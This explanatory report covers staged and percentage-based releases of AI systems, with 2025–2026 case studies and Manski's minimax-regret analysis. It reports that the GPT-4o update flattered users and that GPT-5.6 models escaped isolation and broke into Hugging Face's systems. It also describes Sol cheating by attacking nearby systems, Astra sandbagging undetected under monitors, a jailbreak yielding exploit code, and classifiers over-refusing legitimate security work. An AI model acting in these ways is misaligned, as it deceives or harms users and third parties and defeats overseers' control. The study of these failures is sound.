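# Staged and percentage-based release of AI systems when harm rates are only partly known

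## What is a staged release, and why are harm rates only partly known?

In a staged release, a developer makes an AI system available to more people, or adds functions to it, in steps. Between steps, the developer decides whether to widen access, hold it or withdraw it. Developers stage releases when they do not know how much harm a new system will do once many people use it. The harm rate is the share of users, or of uses, affected by a defined harm over a stated period, such as the share of users who lose money to wrong financial advice within a year. Tests before release usually give only a rough estimate of this rate.

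Stages have no standard length. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) describes the period between releases as time to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. She estimates that substantial research on social effects takes from several weeks to years.

### Forms of staged release

In a percentage rollout, the developer moves a random share of users, say 1 percent, to the new system while everyone else keeps the old one. Software engineers use a similar method, the canary release, which need not select users at random. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, describes canary releases that expand gradually and return to the old version when a warning sign appears, such as an alert about leaked data.

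Selected access means that the developer or a government picks the first users. OpenAI (2020) opened its first commercial service this way, to companies such as Reddit and Quizlet and to some academic researchers. Users picked this way rarely resemble the public. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model, and proposed that a neutral third party choose who gets early access. A company can also start with paying subscribers and reach free users later. The early group is then limited to people willing to pay, and probably leans towards heavy and professional use.

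A developer may instead hold back part of the system. It can publish a weaker version first, but evidence about that version is useful only to the extent that the stronger one behaves similarly. Or it can give everyone the full model with some functions switched off. For example, some operators only let customers ask the model questions at first, and add fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) later.

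Developers can combine these forms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists phased access among the safety measures that developers must consider, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Access starts with registered users and widens if monitoring goes well.

### From GPT-2's weights to access through a server

The term entered AI with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI built it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training (also called weights). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company published the smallest version (124 million parameters) in February, the next (355 million) in May, a third (774 million) in August and the largest (1.5 billion) in November. It held back the larger ones for fear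 that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI began to speak of a "staged release" in May, when it revised its earlier decision to withhold the full model, and some researchers dismissed the exercise as a publicity stunt.

During the nine months, OpenAI gave research partners access to the larger versions and watched public forums for signs of misuse. In August it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan for the largest version. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest. Partners at the Middlebury Institute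 showed that fine-tuning could make the model produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was actually misusing it.

That finding is limited because forum monitoring catches amateurs, and Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues conceded that states and sophisticated criminals could be operating undetected. OpenAI also did not control the supply, since by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing its plan partly to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

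OpenAI could have stopped GPT-2's release after the 355-million-parameter version, but it could not have taken that version back from the people who had downloaded it. In 2020, it instead offered GPT-3 through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and received text in reply, without ever holding the model's weights. OpenAI gave commercial reasons for this, and also argued that it was safer to "broaden access over time" than to publish a model whose availability nobody could later adjust. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the general approach, in which the developer lets people use a system at arm's length and tries to stop them from modifying or copying it.

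Each new stage of GPT-2's release was a bigger model, but for a system on a company's servers, a stage is now usually a bigger group of users or a longer list of functions. The company can also reverse such a stage. Anthropic took two models offline in June 2026, days after their public release, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

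A developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights, because their copies run without the developer's servers. The developer can delete its own download page, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that others may have stored the files or put them up elsewhere. A company that hosts its model can also repair a flaw for every user at once, whereas users of downloaded weights may ignore the repair. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can no longer see what people do with the model. A staged release depends on being able to observe use and withdraw the model, so staging is possible only until the weights are published. The Chinese company Z.AI, for example, gave its GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it through an API, and published the weights last. The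 weights of a hosted model can also leak. Solaiman notes that someone leaked the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its hosted release, before its maker had meant to publish them.

### What testing before release leaves unknown

The most familiar limit on a test is its size. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, observes that trials for the US Food and Drug Administration typically give a new drug to two or three thousand people, though millions of patients may later take it. If a side effect occurs in 1 person in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74 percent chance of showing no cases (0.9999^3000). The same arithmetic applies when a panel of people tests a chatbot.

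Test conditions also differ from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual safety tests because they cover too few situations, they over-represent hard or hostile requests, and models can often recognise them as tests and behave differently. To make testing more realistic, the researchers took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted bad replies in 20 categories, and after release the researchers compared the resulting forecasts with what happened.

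Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. That is useful for telling a common problem from a rare one, but it is a wide margin for deciding whether a system does more good than harm. The least accurate forecast for the model GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (earning the training reward without doing the task as intended). The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. Over 10 million replies, that means about 3,500 cases instead of 170. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were more accurate where rates had changed substantially.

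A bad reply is not yet a harm. Some harms take months to develop and cannot be detected in a short study. Researchers often measure a stand-in, such as cholesterol in place of heart attacks, but Manski warns that it can be very hard to infer the outcome people care about from the stand-in. A company that surveys its users after two weeks learns whether they like the new assistant, but not whether relying on it for a year will weaken their skills.

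Other harms never appear in the developer's records. Someone who loses money to a scam email written with a chatbot may have no account with the chatbot's developer and no way to know which system wrote the email. This is external harm, meaning harm to people other than the user, and it was OpenAI's main worry about GPT-2. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which announced a model that went first to selected partners, acknowledges the general problem: "No evaluation can represent every product configuration, multi-step attack, or real-world workflow."

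### Sampling error and identification problems

More data would reduce only the part of this uncertainty that comes from sampling error. The harm rate in a random sample differs from the rate in the population by chance, and the typical size of the difference is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true harm rate and n is the number of people in the sample. Quadrupling the sample size therefore halves the typical error. If the true harm rate is 1 percent, an estimate from a random sample of 10,000 users is typically off by about 0.1 percentage points, and an estimate from 1 million users by about 0.01.

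An identification problem is a gap in knowledge that more data of the same kind would not close. Suppose a company asks its users whether the assistant has harmed them, half of them answer, and 1 percent of those who answer report a harm. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.5 percent, if none of the users who didn't answer were harmed, to 50.5 percent, if all of them were. A survey ten times as large with the same response rate would not narrow that range. The top of the range is absurd, and most analysts would assume that users who didn't answer resemble those who did, but the precise answer then comes from that assumption. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

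Another example is the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues traced mainly to differences between their simulation and the live product. Simulating more conversations would have made the estimate more precise but left the error in place.

Every comparison of two systems has an identification problem. When a person uses the new assistant this year, nobody can observe the outcome that person would have had under the old one. The usual remedy is an experiment that randomly assigns people to a treatment group, which gets the new system, or a control group, which keeps the old. Because the groups are alike on average, the control group's average outcome can stand in for the average outcome the treatment group would have had under the old system. The experiment gives the average effect on the people in it, but not the effect on any one of them.

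Even a well-run experiment may not show what will happen when people can choose whether to use what was tested. Manski's example is the Perry Preschool Project, an American study in which 67 percent of the children in the preschool group later finished high school, against 49 percent in the control group. If a city offered the programme and let parents decide, the graduation rate could fall outside that range. Suppose that the 33 percent who fail with preschool and the 51 percent who fail without it are different children. Then 16 percent graduate either way, and for the other 84 percent the outcome depends on their parents' choice. If all parents chose well, every child would graduate, and if all chose badly, only 16 percent would. Someone who knows neither how parents choose nor how individual children respond can say only that the rate lies between 16 and 100 percent. An AI company is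 in a similar position if it tests an assistant by switching users over to it and then launches it as an option in a menu.

### A running example

In this invented example, a company has 10 million users and an assistant it understands well enough to treat its effects as known. This assistant, which users have now, is the status quo. The company has built a replacement and must decide who gets it.

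It judges the choice by welfare, the benefits minus the harms summed over everyone affected. It counts the old assistant as zero and finds that the new one would change welfare by between +1 and −4 units per user per year. The units are arbitrary, but such a range could easily arise. For example, the new assistant might bring each user benefits worth 1 unit a year but also cause a serious harm, worth 500 units, to some unknown share of users between zero and 1 percent. At 1 percent, the harm averages 5 units per user, so the change in welfare is 1 − 5 = −4.

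Nobody at the company can justify specific probabilities for the harm rates within the range. This is partial knowledge, which economists also call ambiguity. It matters because the decision can depend on the missing probabilities. A manager who assigns a 90 percent chance to the best case and 10 percent to the worst expects a gain of 0.5 units per user, while a colleague who assigns 70 and 30 percent expects a loss of 0.5.

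The company can still calculate the regret from each mistake, which is the welfare lost compared with the choice it would have made had it known the facts. If it gives the new assistant to all 10 million users and the worst case is true, its regret is 40 million units a year. If it keeps the old one and the best case is true, its regret is 10 million. The minimax regret rule uses these two figures to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The example assumes the effect per user is the same however many people have the new assistant, so a release to 1 million users would change welfare by between −4 million and +1 million units a year.

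## How have AI companies staged releases, and what did they learn?

Six releases between April 2025 and September 2026 show how AI companies make this choice. OpenAI tried an update to its GPT-4o model on a small number of ChatGPT users before releasing it to everyone. The company or the US government picked the first users of four later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These users were often organisations that defend computer systems against attack. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public at once, two months after a related model went to selected organisations.

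### GPT-4o (April 2025)

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

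OpenAI had tested the model on prepared questions, checked its safety (mostly against malicious users) and asked expert staff to talk to it. It then ran an A/B test, in which some users got the new version while others kept the old one. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the model. It has not published how many users were in the test or how long it ran.

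Users in the test seemed to like the new model, and the prepared tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It gave the favourable results more weight than a few people's impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it scored the model partly on the same kind of user rating that OpenAI had used to train the update. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. People often approve of being agreed with, so a sycophantic model can get better ratings while serving its users worse. A larger test would not have solved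 this identification problem, because collecting more ratings does not show whether users are being served better or just agreed with more.

OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that there was a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

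The monitoring that exposed the problem therefore started only after every user had the update. If OpenAI had first given it to 1 percent of its weekly users and watched them for the same two days, about 5 million people would have had the sycophantic model instead of 500 million. That might have been enough to reveal the problem, although some of the warning signs may have depended on how many people had the update.

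OpenAI said it would now block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or testers' judgement. It also added sycophancy to its launch tests and planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many users the update had harmed, even after fully releasing it and then withdrawing it.

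Companies also spread out releases for reasons unrelated to harm. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, an employee said in the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.5* that users would get the model gradually over many hours to keep the service stable. OpenAI usually starts with Pro and Enterprise accounts, then moves to the cheaper Plus plan. A rollout this short leaves too little time to learn much about harm, and the employee mentioned no decision between the steps, though from outside it looks like a staged release.

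### Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026)

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model at the time, to a group of large technology and security firms rather than to the public (Nolan, 2026). The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders the model first, because Anthropic feared it would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely.

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model to search their own code for security flaws.

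Eight weeks later, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Many worked in industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

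The main practical lesson was that checking software flaws, reporting them to the maintainers and fixing them now took longer than finding them, so Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support towards that work. Partners had also begun using the model to write fixes.

The count of 10,000 flaws is incomplete evidence of benefits, because a flaw that someone has found but not repaired is still a danger. It also provides little evidence of the harm rate in a public release. Anthropic had picked partners with strong reasons to fix the flaws, but the harm it feared would come from people with reasons to exploit them.

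Anthropic said that before general release it would need highly robust safeguards against misuse of the model's hacking abilities. The safeguards had to stop attackers while letting defenders work, but Anthropic did not specify a test result that would show they were good enough. It said that it had not yet built such safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It also expected many other developers to have models of similar ability within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, which limited how long a restricted stage could be useful.

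Anthropic has also restricted its later Mythos models. When it introduced Mythos 5.1, access was still limited to a small set of vetted organisations, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page of announcements about these models.

### Claude Fable 5 (June 2026)

On 9 June, a week after it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests or replies.

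Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, more than at any earlier launch. This let it release the model's other abilities to the public even though the classifiers could not precisely separate harmful requests from harmless ones. As a result, some people doing legitimate security work had their requests refused.

The public release lasted three days. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow weakness. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order,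 according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards). They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests of the same material, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration.

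If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere, and the disagreement was partly about how to measure the danger. A regulator could object to any safeguard failure in such a capable model, while Anthropic wanted to count only the danger Fable 5 added beyond that of other available models. However, the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

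Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also made Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Public access resumed on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

The suspension provided no measurement of harm. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and it published no estimate of what its users lost during the 19 days. A comparison of regrets would need estimates of both the harm and the users' losses.

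The company also concluded that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and so no agreed point at which to act. It began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft's four criteria are how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic promised to start adding protections against the most serious jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids, as soon as it had confirmed their severity. The proposal did not include a score at which a company should withdraw a model.

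### GPT-5.6 (June and July 2026)

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna (from most to least capable), to about 20 companies. The US government had approved each company's participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI was vaguer in its own announcement, saying that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve customers one by one.

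OpenAI said the preview was meant to test whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether people with legitimate work could still do it without too many refusals and delays. Twenty vetted companies can provide good evidence about refusals, since they have real work to do and will complain when the model refuses to help. They provide much less evidence about misuse, because companies that want to stay in the programme have little reason to attempt it. For evidence about misuse, OpenAI relied on hired testers who tried to break the safeguards and on more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip) of automated attacks.

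OpenAI had told the government that it hoped to release the models broadly within weeks. Axios reported that officials supported this unless concerns arose during the extra testing. Neither side said what would count as a concern, so this was a loose condition for widening access. OpenAI expected to add more companies in the following week.

The preview ended after 13 days. On 9 July, OpenAI opened all three models to users of ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, and warned that the change could take 24 hours to reach everyone, according to Android Authority (2026).

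On the same day, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the models' risks and safeguards. OpenAI wrote that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. It expected some of this blocking to interfere with harmless work, and planned to loosen the safeguards as it learned from real use. Users whose requests were blocked could send them to a less capable model. OpenAI was thus staging what the model could do as well as who could use it, since broad access began with tight restrictions that the company could relax later.

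In the system card, OpenAI also forecast how often Sol would produce forbidden content. It based these forecasts on users' conversations with GPT-5.5 rather than on the preview, using the simulation method that Williams and colleagues had tested. It predicted that about 8.6 replies per 100,000 would break its harassment rules. Only two categories changed from GPT-5.5 by more than chance would easily explain. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and bad replies about mental health fell from 0.03 to 0.02 percent.

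Such forecasts become more useful when a company later checks them against real use. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed its simulation method. It promised to make this check possible in future reports.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user had asked for in programming tasks, though it still rarely did so. In July, the company disclosed a much more serious case of unauthorised action, in which models it was testing internally escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of those models, and OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened.

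A staged release cannot prevent this kind of external harm, because it can occur when the developer runs the model before any customer has it. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and believed they would have stopped the attack, which would mean the model was more dangerous when used inside the company than when used by customers.

### GPT-6 Astra (September 2026)

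The attack on Hugging Face delayed OpenAI's next major model by several weeks. The company paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). It had also concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for severe risks. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

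OpenAI limited both who could use Astra and what they could do with it. On 3 September, it released the model to organisations in the Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. Their version could review code and repair flaws but refused more advanced tasks, such as writing a working attack to prove that a flaw was real. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that it planned to loosen those limits in the following weeks.

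A small group of "alpha testers" had the advanced functions from the start. It included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name these organisations, Forlini reported. OpenAI said it would watch how Astra performed in this group and widen access through another programme, Daybreak Blue, once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". OpenAI did not say what it would measure or what result would be good enough.

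OpenAI based its case for releasing Astra on tests done before the first stage. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, gave the models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in about half of the runs, while Astra never did.

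OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. This weakens a staged release, because a developer that cannot see what a model is doing may take few detected problems in the first stage as a sign of safety. However, Astra was following instructions in those tests, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The company also added a system that checks for unauthorised actions whenever the model uses tools.

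OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the wider release "messy" on 4 September, after paying customers had gone without Astra, which their plans were supposed to include, Notebookcheck reported. Plus subscribers got only part of what they had expected, and GPT-5.6 Sol remained the best model available to them in ordinary chat. OpenAI gave paid users one extra reset of their usage limits for each day without Astra.

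OpenAI gave safety as a reason for the staged access, but a spokesperson also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity, since Astra was a very large model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of those days were due to caution. The compensation shows that OpenAI treated the wait as a burden on its customers.

### Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026)

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to "trusted cyber defenders" in its Fairwind Program. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that these defenders and Google's own teams would get a version without safeguards against hacking. Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon by then.

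Google announced that it would widen access first to paying API customers and subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan, and then to other users. It said wider access would come as soon as possible, but gave no date for general availability and no test that the first stage had to pass.

The company said it was using feedback from early testers to adjust the safeguards. How much it could learn depends on which version the testers had. Defenders who use Argon without the hacking safeguards can report what the model can do, but not how often those safeguards would block legitimate work.

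As with Mythos Preview, the first published finding was about benefits. The security firm Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in healthcare software used by hospitals around the world. Google said earlier leading models had missed it, but did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw.

Google had similarly released a more specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners in July. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that Google had not published its selection criteria or a date for general release.

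### How the releases compare

In their accounts of these six releases, the companies never describe a rollout to a stated percentage of users. The closest example is OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, since such tests normally assign users at random, but OpenAI said only that it involved "a small number" of users. Without knowing how many users were in the test and how long it ran, outsiders cannot work out how rare a harm it could have detected.

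The steps also varied greatly in size. Anthropic went from about 50 organisations to about 200, and then released Fable 5 to the public. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to all ChatGPT users after a preview that had begun with about 20 companies. A harm that appears only among ordinary users would have been unlikely to appear before the largest step.

| Release | First users | How chosen | Length of first stage | Published rule for widening access |
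|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | A small number of ChatGPT users | A/B test, percentage not given | Not given | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Selected by Anthropic | 8 weeks | In words: robust safeguards against misuse |
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | No selection | 3 days, then a 19-day suspension | None needed |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | Selected, with government approval | 13 days | In words: no concerns during testing |
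| GPT-6 Astra | Daybreak organisations and alpha testers | Selected by OpenAI | Days planned for the standard version | In words: "the right calibration" for advanced cyber functions |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Cyber defenders | Selected by Google | No end date given at launch | Order of groups only |

No company has reported what would have happened if it had released its model to everyone immediately. A company could have learned at least part of this by releasing to a random group first. The illustrative company with 10 million users, for example, could give its new assistant to 100,000 of them at random and compare their outcomes with everyone else's over the same weeks. OpenAI cannot make that comparison between the 20 companies that had GPT-5.6 in June and the people who got it in July, because the two groups differed in too many other ways.

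If a first stage passes without reported harm, the model may be safe, or the selected users may have been careful. The GPT-4o update is the only one of these six cases in which a company described a harmful change that its user test had missed, and OpenAI did so after 500 million people had the model and the failure was public. Companies have less reason to publish detailed accounts of stages that ended without reported problems, so these cases may not be typical.

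## When does uncertainty justify releasing to only some users?

Suppose a company must decide who gets its new system and cannot revise the decision later. It then gains nothing by learning from early users, so the uncertainty itself has to justify any partial release. Economists call it a fractional allocation when the company gives the new system to a share of otherwise similar people and leaves the rest with the old one. Some common decision rules almost never recommend this, while others almost always do.

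Much of the theory comes from the economist Charles Manski, who writes mostly about medicine and education. His results apply to software as long as one person's outcome does not depend on who else has the system, so they do not cover harms that spread between people.

### The x-pox example

Manski imagines a new disease, x-pox, that infects everyone in a community and kills everyone who goes untreated. Researchers have two treatments and know that one works, but not which one. Taking both is fatal. Everyone needs treatment at once, so there is no time for an experiment.

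If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, the whole community either lives or dies. If it gives each treatment to half the community, exactly half will survive. The agency can spread the risk this way, as an investor divides money between stocks and bonds, but a single patient cannot. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

*Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (Manski, 2005) gives an earlier version of the example that includes probabilities. Everyone agrees that treatment B has a 0.7 chance of being the one that works, and treatment A a 0.3 chance. If the agency gives B to a share δ of the population and A to the rest, the survival rate is δ with probability 0.7 and 1 − δ with probability 0.3. The best choice of δ depends on how the agency values different survival rates.

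With linear welfare, each extra survivor counts the same no matter how many others survive. Expected welfare is then 0.7δ + 0.3(1 − δ), which rises with δ, so the agency gives B to everyone and accepts a 30 percent chance that everyone dies.

With logarithmic welfare, each death matters more when fewer people remain, and welfare falls without limit as the survival rate approaches zero. Expected welfare is 0.7 log(δ) + 0.3 log(1 − δ). It peaks at δ = 0.7, where 0.7/δ = 0.3/(1 − δ). The agency therefore treats 70 percent of people with B and 30 percent with A, so at least 30 percent will survive.

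Patients who chose for themselves would all take B, because it gives each of them better odds. Individual choice therefore produces the linear policy even if society would prefer the logarithmic one. Similarly, if a company offered a new assistant as a menu option and all users expected it to be slightly better, they might all switch, and the risk would be as concentrated as in a full release.

Manski gives no general advice on the shape of the welfare function, though he would probably choose something like the logarithm for x-pox, where everyone could die. For most software harms, linear welfare is a reasonable approximation. If a chatbot's bad advice costs 10,000 people their savings, for example, the last loss is about as bad as the first. The argument for the logarithm applies mainly when the possible losses are large compared with everything the affected population has.

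### The minimax regret share

Minimizing maximum regret can lead to releasing to only some users even when welfare is linear, and it requires no probabilities. Suppose a company gives a new system to a share δ of its users. Welfare per user is known to be W under the old system and lies somewhere between L and U under the new one, where L < W < U.

If the new system turns out to be better, the company has wrongly kept it from a share 1 − δ of users, and its regret is at most (U − W)(1 − δ). If the new system turns out to be worse, the company has wrongly given it to a share δ, and its regret is at most (W − L)δ. A wider release reduces the possible regret from withholding a good system but increases the possible regret from releasing a bad one. The larger of these two amounts is as small as possible when they are equal:

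(U − W)(1 − δ) = (W − L)δ

Solving for δ gives the minimax regret share:

δ = (U − W)/(U − L)

In the example of the company with 10 million users, W is 0, U is +1 and L is −4. The share is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, so 2 million users get the new assistant. The table shows the results of this and other choices in units per year, averaged over all 10 million users.

| Share given the new assistant | Regret if the best case is true | Regret if the worst case is true | Largest regret |
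|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Releasing to 20 percent is far better by this measure than releasing to everyone, but only a little better than releasing to nobody. Compared with releasing to nobody, it lowers the largest regret from 1 unit per user to 0.8, or from 10 million units a year to 8 million across all users, but it exposes 2 million people to a possible average loss of 4 units each. The rule reduces regret more when the possible gain and loss are similar. If both were 1 unit, releasing to half the users would cut the largest regret from 1 to 0.5.

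This reasoning rarely justifies a very small release. The formula gives a share of 1 percent only if the worst possible loss is 99 times the best possible gain. In the example, the worst case would have to be −99 units per user, which means a harm rate of 20 percent at 500 units per serious harm. Even then, a 1 percent release would reduce the largest regret by only 1 percent compared with no release. When the range is less extreme, a company needs another reason to start with 1 percent of users, most obviously that it can learn from them and widen access later.

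The company may also be unsure about its old system. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a formula for this case. The share of users who get the new system equals its largest possible advantage over the old one, divided by the sum of that advantage and the old system's largest possible advantage over the new one. Suppose, again for illustration, that the old assistant's welfare lies anywhere between −0.5 and +0.5, and that any combination of the two systems' values is possible. The new assistant could then be better by up to 1.5 units or worse by up to 4.5, and the share rises from 20 to 25 percent. A company that wrongly treats its current system as fully understood would here release the new one to too few users by this rule.

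Manski likes the rule because a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best choice, whatever the facts turn out to be. He also sees a political advantage, since people who disagree about probabilities may still agree on a range. In the example, the manager who gives the best case a 90 percent chance and the colleague who gives it 70 percent could both accept that the effect lies between −4 and +1.

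Minimax regret also gives a missed benefit the same weight as an equal harm. Medicine, by contrast, usually puts the burden of proof on the new treatment. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes how researchers commonly test the hypothesis that a new treatment is no different from the standard one, and recommend keeping the standard one unless the data reject that hypothesis. Someone who thinks it is worse to cause a harm than to withhold an equal benefit can give harms more weight in the welfare numbers. If the company counted each serious harm at 1,000 units instead of 500, the worst case would be −9, and the share of users who get the system would fall to 10 percent.

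### Expected welfare

A company that trusts its probabilities can maximise expected welfare instead. If p is the chance of the best case and 1 − p the chance of the worst, the new assistant changes expected welfare by p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, per user who gets it. This is positive when p is above 80 percent, so with linear welfare the company releases to everyone above that threshold and to nobody below it. At exactly 80 percent, releasing to any share of users gives the same expected welfare.

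The manager would therefore give the assistant to all 10 million users, and the colleague would give it to none. Two people with estimates of 81 and 79 percent would disagree just as completely, although they hold almost the same view of the risk.

A strictly concave welfare function, such as the logarithm, gives losses more weight than equal gains. It can lead to a partial release, but Manski proves that it never does so if the new system's expected effect is zero or negative. A very small release changes welfare almost in proportion to its expected effect, so it gains nothing when that effect is zero and loses when it is negative. A larger release adds risk, which concave welfare penalises. Concave welfare can therefore shrink the release of a system that a company expects to do good, but it cannot justify any release of a system that the company expects to do harm.

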